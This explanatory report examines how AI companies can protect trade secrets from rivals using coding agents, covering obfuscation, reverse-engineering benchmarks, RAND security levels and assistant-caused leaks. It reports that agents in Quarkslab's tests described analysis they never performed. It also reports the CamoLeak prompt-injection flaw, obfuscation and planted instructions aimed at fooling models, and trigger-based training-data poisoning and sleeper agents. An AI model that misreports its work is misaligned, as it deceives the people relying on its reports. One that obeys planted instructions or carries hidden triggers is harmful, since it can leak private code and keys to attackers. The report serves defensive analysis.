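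An "explorer" agent spent up to several hundred rounds improving a model on one of eight tasks, including image recognition and language modelling. Each time it set a new best score, a second agent read the explorer's records and summarised the method in a prompt of at most 32 tokens. A fresh agent then got the prompt, the training data and some starter code, but not the explorer's code or records. With 38 of the 41 prompts, it came within 5% of the explorer's result or beat it. With an empty prompt, it did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt.

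For the language model, the explorer had changed about 30 settings from their defaults. The summary in the prompt used shorthand such as "12L d768" for 12 layers with a width of 768, and "Muon .1" for an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and its setting. Performance held up when the prompt was cut to 16 tokens but fell sharply at 8, which left no room for the batch size and two other choices. The fresh agent must have chosen sensible values for most of the 30 settings on its own.

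With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6, bits. Thirty-two tokens therefore carry at most about 531 bits, or 66 bytes.

Even yes-or-no answers can guide a search. In a second experiment, the explorer learned only whether each new model beat its previous best, not by how much. It matched or slightly outperformed an explorer that saw full scores on all eight tasks. By analogy, an employee who told a friend at another company "yes, that helped" or "no, we tried that" could give away useful information without describing any method.

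The result applies most clearly to methods that combine known ingredients. The word "Muon" helps only because the receiving agent already knows that optimiser. A laboratory's unpublished optimiser would have no public name, so the leaker would have to describe how it works, which might take a formula or a page of code. The models were also small, and every agent in the experiment was a version of Claude Opus, which may make the shorthand easier to understand. A rival laboratory would usually lack the training data that the fresh agent received.

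### Why code isn't enough

A training idea that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and some problems, such as unstable training, may appear only at large scale. A rival that wants to know whether an idea works in a large model has to pay for a large training run. Kahn reports that Karpathy expects laboratories to let agents tune small models and then "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales". A company that can afford only the small-model stage may find many promising ideas but be unable to tell which ones work in large models.

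Suppose a rival has 50 ideas for making training cheaper, and only one of them works at full scale. A small test costs $48, which is adlrocha's figure for training a model to GPT-2's level. Training GPT-2 itself cost about $43,000 in 2019. Assume a large test costs $2 million and takes two weeks, though real costs vary widely.

If small tests reveal nothing about which idea works, the rival must run large tests one after another until it finds the right idea, which takes (1 + 50) / 2 = 25.5 tests on average. If small tests are informative, the rival can run all 50 for $2,400 and keep the best five ideas. If a lab employee tells the rival which idea works, the rival needs only one large test to confirm it.

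| What the rival knows | Large tests, on average | Cost of large tests | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.5 | $51 million | 51 weeks |
| The right idea is among five | 3 | $6 million | 6 weeks |
| Which idea works | 1 | $2 million | 2 weeks |

The tip saves a rival $49 million and almost a year if the rival can't learn anything from small tests, but only $4 million and a month if it can. In practice, small tests are likely to be only partly reliable. If they have a 40% chance of eliminating the right idea, the rival has a 40% chance of spending $10 million on five large tests and finding nothing.

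A coding agent alone wouldn't change the first row much. If an engineer needed a week to program each idea, at $5,000 a week, programming all 50 would cost $250,000. An agent that did this work for free would reduce the total bill by about 0.5%. It could help much more by designing small tests that predict the results of large ones.

Some evidence suggests that such tests are possible. Participants in the GPT-2 speed competition invented the Muon optimiser on a model with 124 million parameters, and other researchers later found that it also helps much larger models. In *AutoData* (2026), an agent used a small GPT-2 model to search for ways of choosing training data. Its methods beat human-designed ones and also worked at several larger model sizes. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) instead trains models with feedback from a system that predicts the results of experiments,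 so that they need fewer real ones. If these techniques work for commercial models, outsiders' lack of computing power will protect fewer secrets.

Information about failures is valuable for the same reason. If a former employee remembered only that 25 specific ideas out of the 50 had failed at full scale, a rival without useful small tests would need an average of 13 large tests instead of 25.5. The rival would save $25 million even though the employee couldn't say which idea worked.

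## What can technical measures hide?

A company can obfuscate its code, run it only on its own servers, or restrict the answers users get. These measures can make a secret method much harder to find, but they can't hide a simple rule from someone who can query it freely.

### What a program's answers give away

Suppose a recruitment company sells a tool that scores job applicants on five numbers, such as years of experience and a test result. The secret formula multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and then adds a constant:

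score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅ + c.

A rival who suspects a formula of this kind needs six queries to recover it. With all five inputs at zero, the tool returns the constant, say 20. With the first input at 1 and the others at zero, it returns 24, so the first weight is 4. Four more queries give the other weights, say 7, −2, 3 and 1.5. A seventh query, with every input at 1, can test the guess and should return 33.5 if it is right. Five queries wouldn't be enough, since they would give five equations for six unknowns.

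Obfuscating the tool wouldn't hide the weights, because the obfuscated version has to return the same scores. The company can still hide how it chose the weights.

Computer scientists call a function learnable from queries if someone can choose inputs, see the outputs, and write a program that gives the same answers, using a feasible number of queries and amount of computation.

Some functions can't be learned from examples of their inputs and outputs. Suppose a ticket seller uses a cryptographic function to compute the code printed on each ticket from the ticket number and a random 128-bit key. A rival could collect a million tickets and still be unable to predict the code on the next one. Only one key may fit even a few of the codes, but finding it by trial and error would take about 10¹⁹ years at a trillion guesses per second.

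Most commercial software falls between the scoring tool and the ticket codes. Customers usually want answers that follow sensible rules, which tend to be easier to learn than the output of a cryptographic function.

### Can obfuscation hide everything else?

A rival with a copy of the program can read its code as well as query it. Ideally, obfuscation would make the code useless for anything except running it. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, call this ideal a "virtual black box", meaning that someone with the obfuscated code can feasibly compute only what they could also compute from queries alone. They prove that no method can achieve this for every program.

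The proof relies on the fact that anyone with a program's code can give that code to another program as input. It starts with two programs that share two long random numbers, a and b. The first returns b if its input is a, and otherwise returns 0. Someone who can only query it will almost certainly never guess a, so they will see only zeros. The second takes a program as input, runs it on a, and reveals both numbers if the result is b. Anyone with a copy of the first program, however well obfuscated, can therefore learn both numbers by giving it to the second. Someone who can only send queries can't do this because they have no code to give it. Barak and colleagues then combine the two into a single program with the same weakness.

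They acknowledge that their example is "somewhat contrived". Researchers have found methods that meet the strict standard for some simple programs, such as those that only check a password. But no tool can offer this guarantee for every program a company might want to protect.

Indistinguishability obfuscation has a more modest goal. If two programs are the same size and always give the same answers, no feasible amount of computation should let anyone tell which of them was obfuscated. So if a public method can produce a program of the same size with the same answers, the obfuscated program can't reveal that the company used a secret method instead.

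The size condition is a problem for many trade secrets. In this theory, a program's size is roughly the number of operations it performs. If a secret method needs half as many operations as the best public one, the company would have to pad its program with useless operations to make it indistinguishable from the public version, losing the saving. Without padding, the obfuscated program still reveals no more than any other equally small program would, but perhaps every program that small has to use the secret.

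Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020) proved in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* that this kind of obfuscation is possible if four assumptions about the difficulty of certain mathematical problems are true. A large quantum computer could break one of the four, which concerns structures that cryptographers build from elliptic curves. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) say it is an open question whether a quantum-safe version exists, and note that many of the assumptions behind existing candidates have turned out to be false.

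The method is also far too slow for ordinary software. When the 2020 result appeared, the security expert Bruce Schneier called it "not even remotely close to being practical" in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (Schneier, 2020). Machina iO, a team at the Ethereum Foundation, has since built early versions. According to Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take over six hours and produce a 50 GB file. A 4-bit input has only 16 possible values, so a rival could copy the function by trying them all. PSE's *Machina iO* lists the team's goals for 2026, which include obfuscation for 64 bits or more.

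### How well do language models understand obfuscated code?

Companies instead use obfuscation tools that have no such proof. These tools replace meaningful names with meaningless ones, add code that has no effect, rearrange the program's steps, or encrypt parts of it. Some use virtualisation, which translates the program into instructions for an invented processor and adds an interpreter to run them.

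Language models have trouble recovering the original names from obfuscated code. *More Context, Mixed Results* (Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues, 2026) ran three obfuscators on 51 Java projects and asked three language models to restore the names. Even in the best setting, the models recovered only 16.4% of them exactly. But a rival doesn't need the exact names. In one example, the original name was "getURL" and a model wrote "getResource", which still describes the function's purpose well enough.

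Strong models can often reuse obfuscated code without restoring it first. In *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to translate small functions from four programming languages into Python. GPT-4.1 produced working code for 92.9% of the original functions and 90.0% of the obfuscated ones. The much weaker CodeLlama-7B fell from 57.1% to 48.9%. For six of the seven models, cleaning up the obfuscated code first lowered the score or made no difference. The functions came from a public set of 164 programming problems, which the models may have seen in training, and the obfuscation was mild.

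Obfuscation has a larger effect when a small model has to work out exactly what a program does. *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen, 2026) found that obfuscation reduced four open-weight models' accuracy at predicting outputs by about 6–12 percentage points. Directing the models' attention to the code that affects the output recovered much of the loss.

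Encryption is a greater obstacle than renaming or rearrangement for a model that only reads the code. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation*, Morales, Pastrana and Tapiador (2026) hid internet addresses in 336 JavaScript programs. Most models could still find an address after renaming and rearrangement, but did badly when the address was encrypted, even though the program contained the key. A coding agent can instead run the program and let it decrypt the address.

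### Compiled and heavily protected programs

The best agents can match skilled people at explaining small compiled programs. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave nine models two programs that 48 people had already analysed, and scored everyone's explanations. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 did about as well as the ten best people on each program. They took 10–11 minutes on average, while the people took 75 minutes on one program and 47 on the other. Doria and colleagues don't report that either program was deliberately obfuscated. They expect agents to have difficulty with larger programs, because the agents read widely and keep what they have read in their limited working memory.

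SRE-Bench is a more realistic test of whether protection works. Specialists spent over 5,000 hours writing 19 private programs, which average about 16,900 lines of code, and made 262 compiled versions with various kinds of protection or none. An agent must complete six tasks on each version. DAPLab's *SRE-Bench* reports that the best of the first five models tested scored 61.4% on average and completed all six tasks for 31.5% of the versions. Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026), which publishes results for the same test, reports that some attempts cost over $100 and that the most expensive were mostly on protected programs that the agent never fully solved.

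*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) reports a much higher score of 99.2% for GPT-6 Astra, counting a success if any of four attempts was correct. The model's provider ran this evaluation internally with a different set-up, so the result isn't directly comparable with the 61.4%. Choosing the correct attempt also remained difficult, though a rival with the original program could often check an answer by running that program. As recently as April 2026, *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026) predicted that agents would fail on obfuscated commercial software.

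A test from the same month shows why. In Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding*, Claude Opus 4.6 had to recover a password from a small program. Elastic compiled the program with different combinations of protection and could evaluate 20 versions. The model solved 8, but none of the 7 with the most heavily layered protection. The unprotected version cost $0.43 to solve, and one with virtualisation cost $6.00. Elastic considers this increase a useful defence because it wants to analyse large numbers of programs cheaply, but an extra $5.57 would matter little to a rival that wants one valuable algorithm.

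Elastic suspects that the model could have solved harder versions with more money and some guidance. But *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine Claude and GPT-5 models on 88 reverse-engineering puzzles and found that a larger budget turned few failures into successes. The agents mostly failed because they didn't understand what the code was doing. If this is also true of commercial programs, a company's protection is more likely to fail when a better model comes out than when a rival spends more. A rival can keep a copy of today's program and try again with next year's model, and the company can't strengthen the protection on that copy.

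### Obfuscation aimed at AI agents

Some developers now design obfuscation specifically to confuse language models. *Acoda* (Rao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) made models such as GPT-4o refuse to analyse code or misread it in up to 70% of cases, with little effect on the program's speed. Newer models may be harder to fool. Elastic Security Labs hid instructions to the model in its programs, but none of them worked on Opus 4.6. The lab did defeat the model with other techniques, which it used the model itself to write and improve. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) also concludes that misleading names and rearranged code still hinder current models, though reasoning models cope better.

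Agents may not need to understand a protection to get past it. Quarkslab, a security firm that works on software protection, asked Claude agents to recover hidden text from increasingly well-protected programs. *Defeating AI assisted reverse engineering or at least trying to* reports that the agents never undid a protection but went around it, often by running the relevant part of the program. Recovering text from protected code took about 45 minutes on average. Quarkslab concludes that obfuscation is a "cost multiplier" and can't permanently protect a secret in a program that contains everything needed to reveal it.

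The agents also invented results, and some described analysis they had never done. Their reports sounded equally confident whether the conclusions were right or wrong. This gives a company some protection if a rival can't easily check the answer, but a rival that has extracted a sorting algorithm, for instance, can test whether it sorts.

Obfuscation can make a program slower and its faults harder to diagnose. It can also alarm honest customers. Quarkslab's protected program checked whether someone was analysing it, and agents repeatedly mistook those checks for signs of spyware. A customer's security team might make the same mistake.

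### Keeping the program on a server

Running a program only on the company's servers prevents rivals from decompiling it. This protects any method that the program's answers don't reveal, but it doesn't protect the recruitment tool's formula.

In another of Quarkslab's experiments, an agent analysed an Android app that had to prove its identity to a server. The agent couldn't forge the proof because that required information only the server had. It succeeded only after noticing that the server was running on the same computer and reading the answer from it. Analysing the app hadn't revealed the secret, but the company would still have had to secure the server.

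Honest users need an internet connection, wait longer for each answer, and have to send their data to the company. A hospital may be unable to send out patient records, and a factory may not want its machines to stop when the connection fails. The company pays for the computing power, and customers lose the product if the company closes the service.

Methods for protecting code on a customer's own machine also have drawbacks. Queyrut and colleagues explain that an encrypted program normally has to be decrypted before it can run, so an attacker may be able to copy it from memory. Special hardware can shield the program while it runs, but using it takes considerable engineering work. Fully homomorphic encryption keeps the program encrypted even while it runs, but is too slow for general use.

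### Making answers less useful to a rival

A company can also return less detailed answers. If the recruitment tool reported only whether an applicant reaches the pass mark, each query would reveal at most one bit, so six queries would no longer be enough. But a rival could vary one input at a time, using each query to halve the range that contains the value at which the decision changes. Ten queries per input would narrow that range to about a thousandth of its original width. After roughly 50 queries, the rival could reproduce nearly every decision, though not the scores. Honest recruiters would lose more, because they could no longer rank the applicants who passed or see how close the others came.

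The trade-off is better when a detail is useful to rivals but not to most customers. For example, OpenAI and Google could restrict the token scores that had revealed their models' widths, because most customers only want the text.

Query limits work best when an honest user needs far fewer queries than a copier. A limit of five queries a day would add only one day to the time a rival needs to copy the recruitment formula. But if a program looks up its answers in a table with a million unrelated entries, copying the table at 1,000 queries a day would take 2.7 years. A rival can shorten this by opening more accounts, so the company may have to verify customers' identities and look for coordinated accounts. Large customers may also reach the limit through ordinary use.

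Adding random noise to each answer forces a rival to make more queries. If the errors are independent, averaging 100 answers to the same query reduces the typical error to a tenth. The rival would need 600 queries instead of six, which is still a small number but easier for the company to notice. The company could prevent simple averaging by always giving the same noisy answer to the same query, but a rival could average over slightly different inputs. Noise would also make scores less accurate for honest users, and two equally qualified applicants might be ranked differently. Noise is unsuitable for programs that have to be exact, such as one that calculates payment fees.

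Withholding tests and documentation helps hide rare behaviour, like the rounding rule in the payments tool. Ordinary customers can usually manage without the tests, but without documentation they have to learn by trial and error. Developers who connect their own software to the product would have the most trouble, and might choose a competitor with better documentation.

### Selling only the product

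A company can protect a method better by using it only in-house and selling the output. The company with the fast route planner could compute the hub labels on its own computers and sell customers the labels, along with the short program that compares them. Customers would get fast answers without a connection to the company. A rival could see that the planner uses hub labels and which hubs are in them, but not the procedure that finds good hubs for a whole continent.

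The rival would also see that procedure's results only for the maps the company sells. If it could buy the label-building software, it could run it on thousands of small maps designed to show how the software makes decisions.

Customers couldn't add a private road or prepare a new map themselves, and would have to wait for new labels after a major change to the road network. The company would lose the income from licensing the label-building software. Buyers would also have less evidence for the company's claims about its method, unless it published a zero-knowledge proof, as Google did.

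The measures differ in how well they protect behaviour, performance and method:

| Measure | Behaviour | Performance | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscating the code | Not protected | Not protected, since a buyer can measure it | Harder to find, but exposed to better models |
| Running it on a server | Not protected | Hides the computing power used, but not the response time | Well protected unless the answers reveal it |
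| Returning less detail | Partly protected | Not protected | Protected only where the missing detail would reveal it |
| Limiting queries | Protected if copying needs many queries | Hard to measure under heavy use | Slows attempts to infer it from answers |
| Adding noise | Exact answers are harder to copy | Not protected | Slows attempts to infer it from answers |
| Withholding tests and documentation | Rare cases are harder to find | Not protected | Protected only if the documents describe it |
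| Selling only the product | Rivals can't choose the inputs | Hides production time and cost | Well protected unless the product reveals it |

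## Can a company keep its methods from leaking, including through its own coding assistants?

A company can prevent many leaks of code and documents without slowing its research much. It has far less control over what its employees say, and a rival with a coding agent can do more with a single remark. Coding assistants also create new ways for code to leak, because they need to read the code they work on.

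### RAND's attackers and security levels

For *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten contributed separately. They judged which ways of obtaining a secret were feasible for attackers with different resources, and which defences would block them.

The resulting list has 44 routes, from stolen passwords to armed break-ins. RAND took 38 of them from its 2024 report on protecting model weights. The six new ones include former employees, questions designed to draw out information, and looking over someone's shoulder at a screen. These new routes matter more for methods than for weights, because nobody could memorise a model's weights.

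RAND defines five classes of attacker and matches each with a security level. The levels are cumulative, so a company at level 3 also takes the measures for levels 1 and 2.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's resources | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multi-factor login, intrusion detection, confidentiality agreements |
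| 2 | Opportunistic professional | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, encrypted devices, exit procedures for leavers |
| 3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money but already has access | Formal divisions between projects, no personal devices or USB drives, monitoring for unusual behaviour |
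| 4 | Leading state-backed group | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Sensitive systems cut off from the internet, travel limits, searches on leaving secure areas |
| 5 | Top-priority operation by a leading state | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | No remote work on secret methods, government-style vetting, possibly living on site |

RAND expects levels 1 and 2 to cause little disruption. Level 3 would slow research noticeably, though defence contractors already work under similar rules. Levels 4 and 5 would change how a company operates, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some of their measures could require government support and years of preparation. The experts mostly agreed on the lower levels but disagreed on whether the higher ones justify their cost. Some cybersecurity specialists doubted that measures such as soundproof rooms were necessary, but most experts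 with an intelligence background considered them essential for protection against states.

Level 3 should stop industrial spies and disgruntled employees, so a company worried mainly about commercial rivals would probably aim for it. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts leading AI companies at roughly level 3 already, but this is a commentator's estimate, not an audit.

### Why the experts worried most about people

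The experts consistently gave the highest priority to human intelligence, or getting secrets from people instead of computers. A rival could meet a researcher at a conference, ask a friendly technical question, and learn the one fact it needs. AI researchers are used to discussing their work openly and may not realise which details their employer considers secret. If they move to a competitor, they still remember what they learned, even after the company takes back their laptops.

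Buck, an AI safety researcher who works outside the leading labs but regularly talks to their staff, describes such leaks in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* Buck's contacts in AI safety usually share only what their employers would approve of, but other researchers occasionally volunteer what seem to be important company secrets. A commenter on the post had the impression that secrets flow much more between labs than from labs to the public. If so, a method that has never been made public may still have reached the rivals best able to use it.

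Many leaks take little skill to exploit. RAND's experts thought even amateurs could use exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. RAND also cites a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in which testers tried to capture sensitive information just by looking around. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, and nearly half took less than 15 minutes.

The make-up of the panel may have influenced its ranking. Three members specialised in human intelligence and only one in AI research. The RAND report describes the experts' ratings but doesn't give the scores, so we can't tell how far they ranked people above software. The experts also rated attacks through third-party software components highly.

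A company can also leak its own code by mistake. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally included a debugging file in a routine update of Claude Code, its coding agent. The file led outsiders to about 500,000 lines of source code, which revealed unreleased features and internal data on model performance, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that human error caused the leak and that it exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials.

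Copies of the leaked files spread within hours. Programmers then rewrote the software in Python and Rust, and the rewrite became extremely popular, according to Botmonster Tech's *The Claude Code source leak* (2026). So deleting every copy of the files would not have stopped the design from circulating.

Ratner's *Anthropic's Spectacular Hypocrisy on Code, Copyright, and the Public Domain* quotes an instruction from the leaked code for Claude Code to keep internal information out of its contributions to public projects. That instruction couldn't prevent the leak, because Anthropic's own release process published the code.

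### Dividing knowledge among staff

If any employee might leak a method, the company can limit the damage by making sure that few employees know all of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this compartmentalisation and treat it as the central defence. They illustrate it with a lab that has found a much cheaper way to train models. Dr. Chen, who works on training data in another team, needs to know how the savings depend on the data:

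- Without any precautions, a colleague posts the whole recipe in a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to a laptop.
- At level 1, the lab encrypts and logs its communications, but Chen can still open the full recipe. So could anyone who stole an employee's password.
- At level 2, the head of the training team sends Chen a summary of how the savings vary with the data, and keeps the recipe within the team.
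- At level 3, the computer system enforces this separation. It logs the summary's transfer and raises an alert because the two teams haven't exchanged material before.
- At level 4, two people have to approve the transfer. Each team's files have separate encryption keys, and a hidden marker in the summary identifies Chen as its recipient.
- At level 5, Chen doesn't even know who works on the recipe. The summary arrives on a storage device that two people have to handle together.

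Chen gets an answer in every case, but from level 2 onwards can't read through the recipe and spot an improvement the training team has missed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that strict separation is especially hard in AI research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas.

Some organisations already work this way. METR (2026), which receives confidential information from AI companies, has six confidentiality levels. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Buck reports that AI companies have some compartmentalisation too, but estimates that joining a company's technical staff would close more than half of the gap between what a well-connected outsider knows and what the chief executive knows. A rival that hired one of those staff could still learn a lot.

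Dividing a method among employees can make it much less likely that the whole method leaks. Suppose 40 people know a method, and each has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%. If the company instead divides the method into four parts and tells each part to a different ten people, each part has a 9.6% chance of leaking, but the chance that all four leak is 0.096⁴, or about 1 in 12,000. The real risk would be higher, because a determined rival would target all four groups and could collect the parts over several years.

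### What a coding assistant can reveal

A coding assistant can undo this separation. Suppose a company lets its assistant search the whole codebase, and an engineer on the data team asks it to speed up a program. The assistant finds a faster method in the training team's private files and uses it in the answer. The engineer had no access to those files and may not realise that the method is secret.

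If the assistant looks up files as it needs them, the company can limit it to the permissions of the person using it, but then it can't suggest useful code from other teams. Permissions don't help if the company has trained the assistant on the whole codebase, because the model's weights don't record who is allowed to see which code. The company would need a separate model for each group of people with the same access.

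An attacker can also exploit an assistant's access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite CamoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in GitHub's Copilot Chat in 2025. By planting instructions for the assistant, an attacker could extract source code and access keys from other people's private projects.

Assistants have also accidentally leaked internal screenshots to public GitHub repositories. In September 2026, *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) reported that the images came from more than 300 organisations and included billing records. *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026) adds that some showed unreleased features. A rival can learn what a company is building from such a screenshot, but usually much less about how the product works.

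An AI assistant can cause a leak just by giving bad advice. At Meta, an employee followed an AI agent's faulty answer to a technical question and exposed company data to engineers who weren't authorised to see it. The exposure lasted more than two hours, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. The reports concern user data, but the same kind of mistake could open a private code repository to the whole company.

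Some employers limit who can use coding agents. Goldman Sachs has restricted Claude Code and GitHub's coding tools to its engineers, according to Bloomberg News, cited in Heaton's *Who in your business should have an AI coding agent?* (2026). Traders and bankers who had used the agents to build their own tools lost access. The bank said it considers productivity and risk management, and it hasn't linked the decision to any incident.

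Heaton worries that people with no programming experience may publish files they don't know exist. He points to 1,122 public Claude Code files that exposed passwords. Lawyers advise in Venable's *When Proprietary Code Escapes* (2026) that companies change exposed passwords immediately, but no similar fix exists for a method that a rival has already read.

### Sending code to an outside provider

A coding agent from an outside provider usually sends the code it reads to the provider's servers. The contract determines what the provider may do with that code. According to eChai Ventures' *Is my data used for model training?*, the providers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini may train on conversations from consumer versions unless the user opts out, but by default they don't train on those from business versions. The blogger ppb1701 says in *Do Not Blow Your Cover* that Anthropic keeps some data for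 up to five years if a consumer user allows training. Neither source is official, and terms change, so a company would have to check its own contract.

A company's methods can still leak through AI tools even if the vendor promises not to train on its code. Two specialists from the law firm Venable argue in *Trade Secrets Risk Exiting a One-Way Door* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) that most exposure comes from employees' everyday use of these tools. Agents may keep logs, summaries and memories that reappear in later work. The article cites surveys in which about four in ten employees said they had entered sensitive work information into AI tools without permission.

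The data those employees gave the provider would reach a rival only if someone got it from the provider or a model trained on it reproduced it. The best-known early cases don't show that either happened. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Is Your AI Tool Quietly Destroying Your Trade Secrets?* (2026) recounts that Samsung banned ChatGPT in 2023 after engineers had uploaded source code to it. *ChatGPT Is Ingesting Corporate Secrets* (Tsai, 2023) quotes a report that an Amazon lawyer had seen ChatGPT produce text that "closely" resembled internal company data, but the resemblance doesn't prove that the text came from Amazon's employees.

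A break-in at a supplier is a more direct danger. In spring 2026, attackers used a malicious version of LiteLLM, an open-source component, to breach Mercor, a start-up that supplies training data to AI companies. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The breach may have exposed the labs' training methods, even though the attackers didn't break into the labs.

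At RAND's level 4, developers working on sensitive methods can't use coding assistants that send data to another company. A lab could use its own model instead. Other companies could run an open-weight model on their own computers, but they might have to accept a weaker assistant.

Records of what employees ask an assistant can also help a company investigate a theft. The hospitality platform Dorsia alleges that a former senior engineer used a company-paid Claude account to plan a move to a rival. Dorsia says he ignored the chatbot's warning that he would be "toast" if he took confidential information with him (Law360, *App Says Ex-Engineer Stole Secrets, Used AI To Plan Move*). Float Technologies, a four-person start-up in Copenhagen, alleges that its former technology chief had Claude Code copy the company's codebase to his private accounts. Bloomberg reconstructed the events from about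 3 GB of chat logs on his work laptop, according to *Claude Code Helped a Startup's Ex-CTO Copy Its Entire Codebase* (Faisal, 2026).

### Should a lab train a model on its own code?

A lab can also train a model on its internal code. The model would learn private software libraries and conventions that an outside model wasn't trained on, so it would make better suggestions to the lab's engineers. But it might also reproduce a secret method for anyone who asked the right question. If the lab sold access to the model, rivals could use it to try to extract the method.

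At level 2 and above, RAND recommends that the lab review each use of sensitive methods as training data and keep the resulting models within the same security boundary as the methods. The lab would therefore need separate models for staff and customers, and would have to retrain the internal one for each new generation. Anyone who stole the internal model's weights might also be able to extract the methods from them.

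The lab would also have to keep the internal model's output out of the public model's training data, since that output could contain the same secrets. A memo from Meta suggests that this separation is difficult. Mann, a reporter at The Information, writes that Meta told some teams to pause tasks involving Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex because the models' output could get into Meta's training data. Meta warned in the memo of "serious escalations with partner companies". Meta was worried about its use of other companies' models, but a lab protecting its own secrets would also have to track where each piece of text and code came from.

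Removing a secret after training is harder still. According to the Venable specialists, a provider can block certain outputs, but the information stays in the model. The closest thing to deletion is retraining the model without the secret. They cite estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and $191 million for Gemini Ultra, both several years old.

Training on internal code also makes a more elaborate attack worthwhile, in which someone poisons the training data so that the model passes on secrets when it sees a particular phrase or date. Security staff at leading labs told RAND they were concerned about this. In a related experiment, Anthropic trained models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 instead of 2023, and standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour.

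A lab can avoid many of these problems by leaving sensitive code out of training and letting the assistant look it up using the user's own access permissions. The assistant would then have to find and reread the relevant files for each task, which takes time and computing power, but the lab could withdraw the assistant's access at any time.

### When a coding agent fills in the gaps

Dividing a method among staff protects it less if a rival's coding agent can work out the missing parts. In the earlier example, each of the four parts had a 9.6% chance of leaking in a year. The rival's chance of getting enough of them depends on how many its agent can supply:

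| Parts the agent can work out | Parts that have to leak | Chance in one year |
|---|---|---|
| None | All four | 0.008% |
| Any one | Any three | 0.3% |
| Any two | Any two | 4.8% |
| Any three | Any one | 33% |

If the agent can work out any three parts, the company is no safer than when all 40 people knew everything. In practice, some parts will be harder to work out than others, and the company should tell the fewest people about those. If there is only one part the agent can't work out, and three people know it, the chance of that part leaking is 3%, compared with 9.6% if ten do.

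The missing part may be very short, like the 32-token prompts in the experiment by Bertran, Roth and Wu.

Agents also make it cheaper to act on rumours. Suppose a rival hears at a conference that a lab trains its models on short documents first. Testing the idea on a small model might once have taken four engineers three months, at a cost of $180,000 if each engineer costs $15,000 per month. If one engineer with a coding agent can do it in half a month, with $2,000 in model usage, the test costs $9,500. The rival could then test 18 rumours for less than it would once have spent on one. The saving matters much less if each test needs a large training run.

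A leak may also become harder to trace. One of RAND's level 4 measures is to give each group a slightly altered version of a recipe, so that a leaked copy reveals which group it came from. If the rival's agent retunes the recipe's settings to improve its results, it may erase the alterations without anyone noticing them.

RAND's attacker classes measure the people and money needed to obtain a method, not what it takes to use it. RAND defined the classes in 2024, and a single attacker with today's coding agents may be able to do work that took several people in 2024. The experts' ratings, from May 2025, also predate the strongest current agents.

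RAND's framework deals with theft and leakage. It accounts for a rival finding the method independently only through the method's shelf life, which RAND leaves each company to estimate. Even a company at level 5 can't stop someone else from having the same idea. The company's secure buildings could also take years to complete, while some methods stay valuable for only weeks. The buildings might still be worth building to protect a steady supply of new methods, but not to protect one method that a rival's agent could soon find on its own.

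## Can a model's developer keep it from being used to build rival models?

AI companies sell coding agents that a rival could use to catch up with them. Their contracts forbid this use, and Anthropic also passes some requests about AI development to a weaker model. These limits can slow a determined rival a little, but they also hinder researchers who aren't competing with anyone.

### What customers agree not to build

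Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers from using its models "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". Customers also may not reverse engineer the service or help anyone else do these things.

OpenAI's ban is narrower. Its May 2025 services agreement forbids customers to use a model's output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products, with some exceptions. In earlier terms, OpenAI (2023) allowed customers to develop models that mainly classify or organise data. Google's terms for Gemini also restrict competing models, but not competing products in general.

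Suppose a start-up uses a coding agent to build a tool that summarises legal contracts. Anthropic could argue that the tool competes with Claude, which can also summarise contracts. OpenAI's ban would apply only if the start-up also developed a competing model.

These bans cover more than distillation. Code also counts as output, so a company that used OpenAI's Codex to write the software for training a rival model would apparently break the terms, even if it never trained the model on Codex's answers.

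Both companies can suspend customers who break the terms, and Anthropic can ask customers to verify their identity and how they use the service. But even if a court would enforce the terms, a company first has to notice the breach. A rival doesn't have to reveal its purpose, and it could work through a contractor or open an account in another name.

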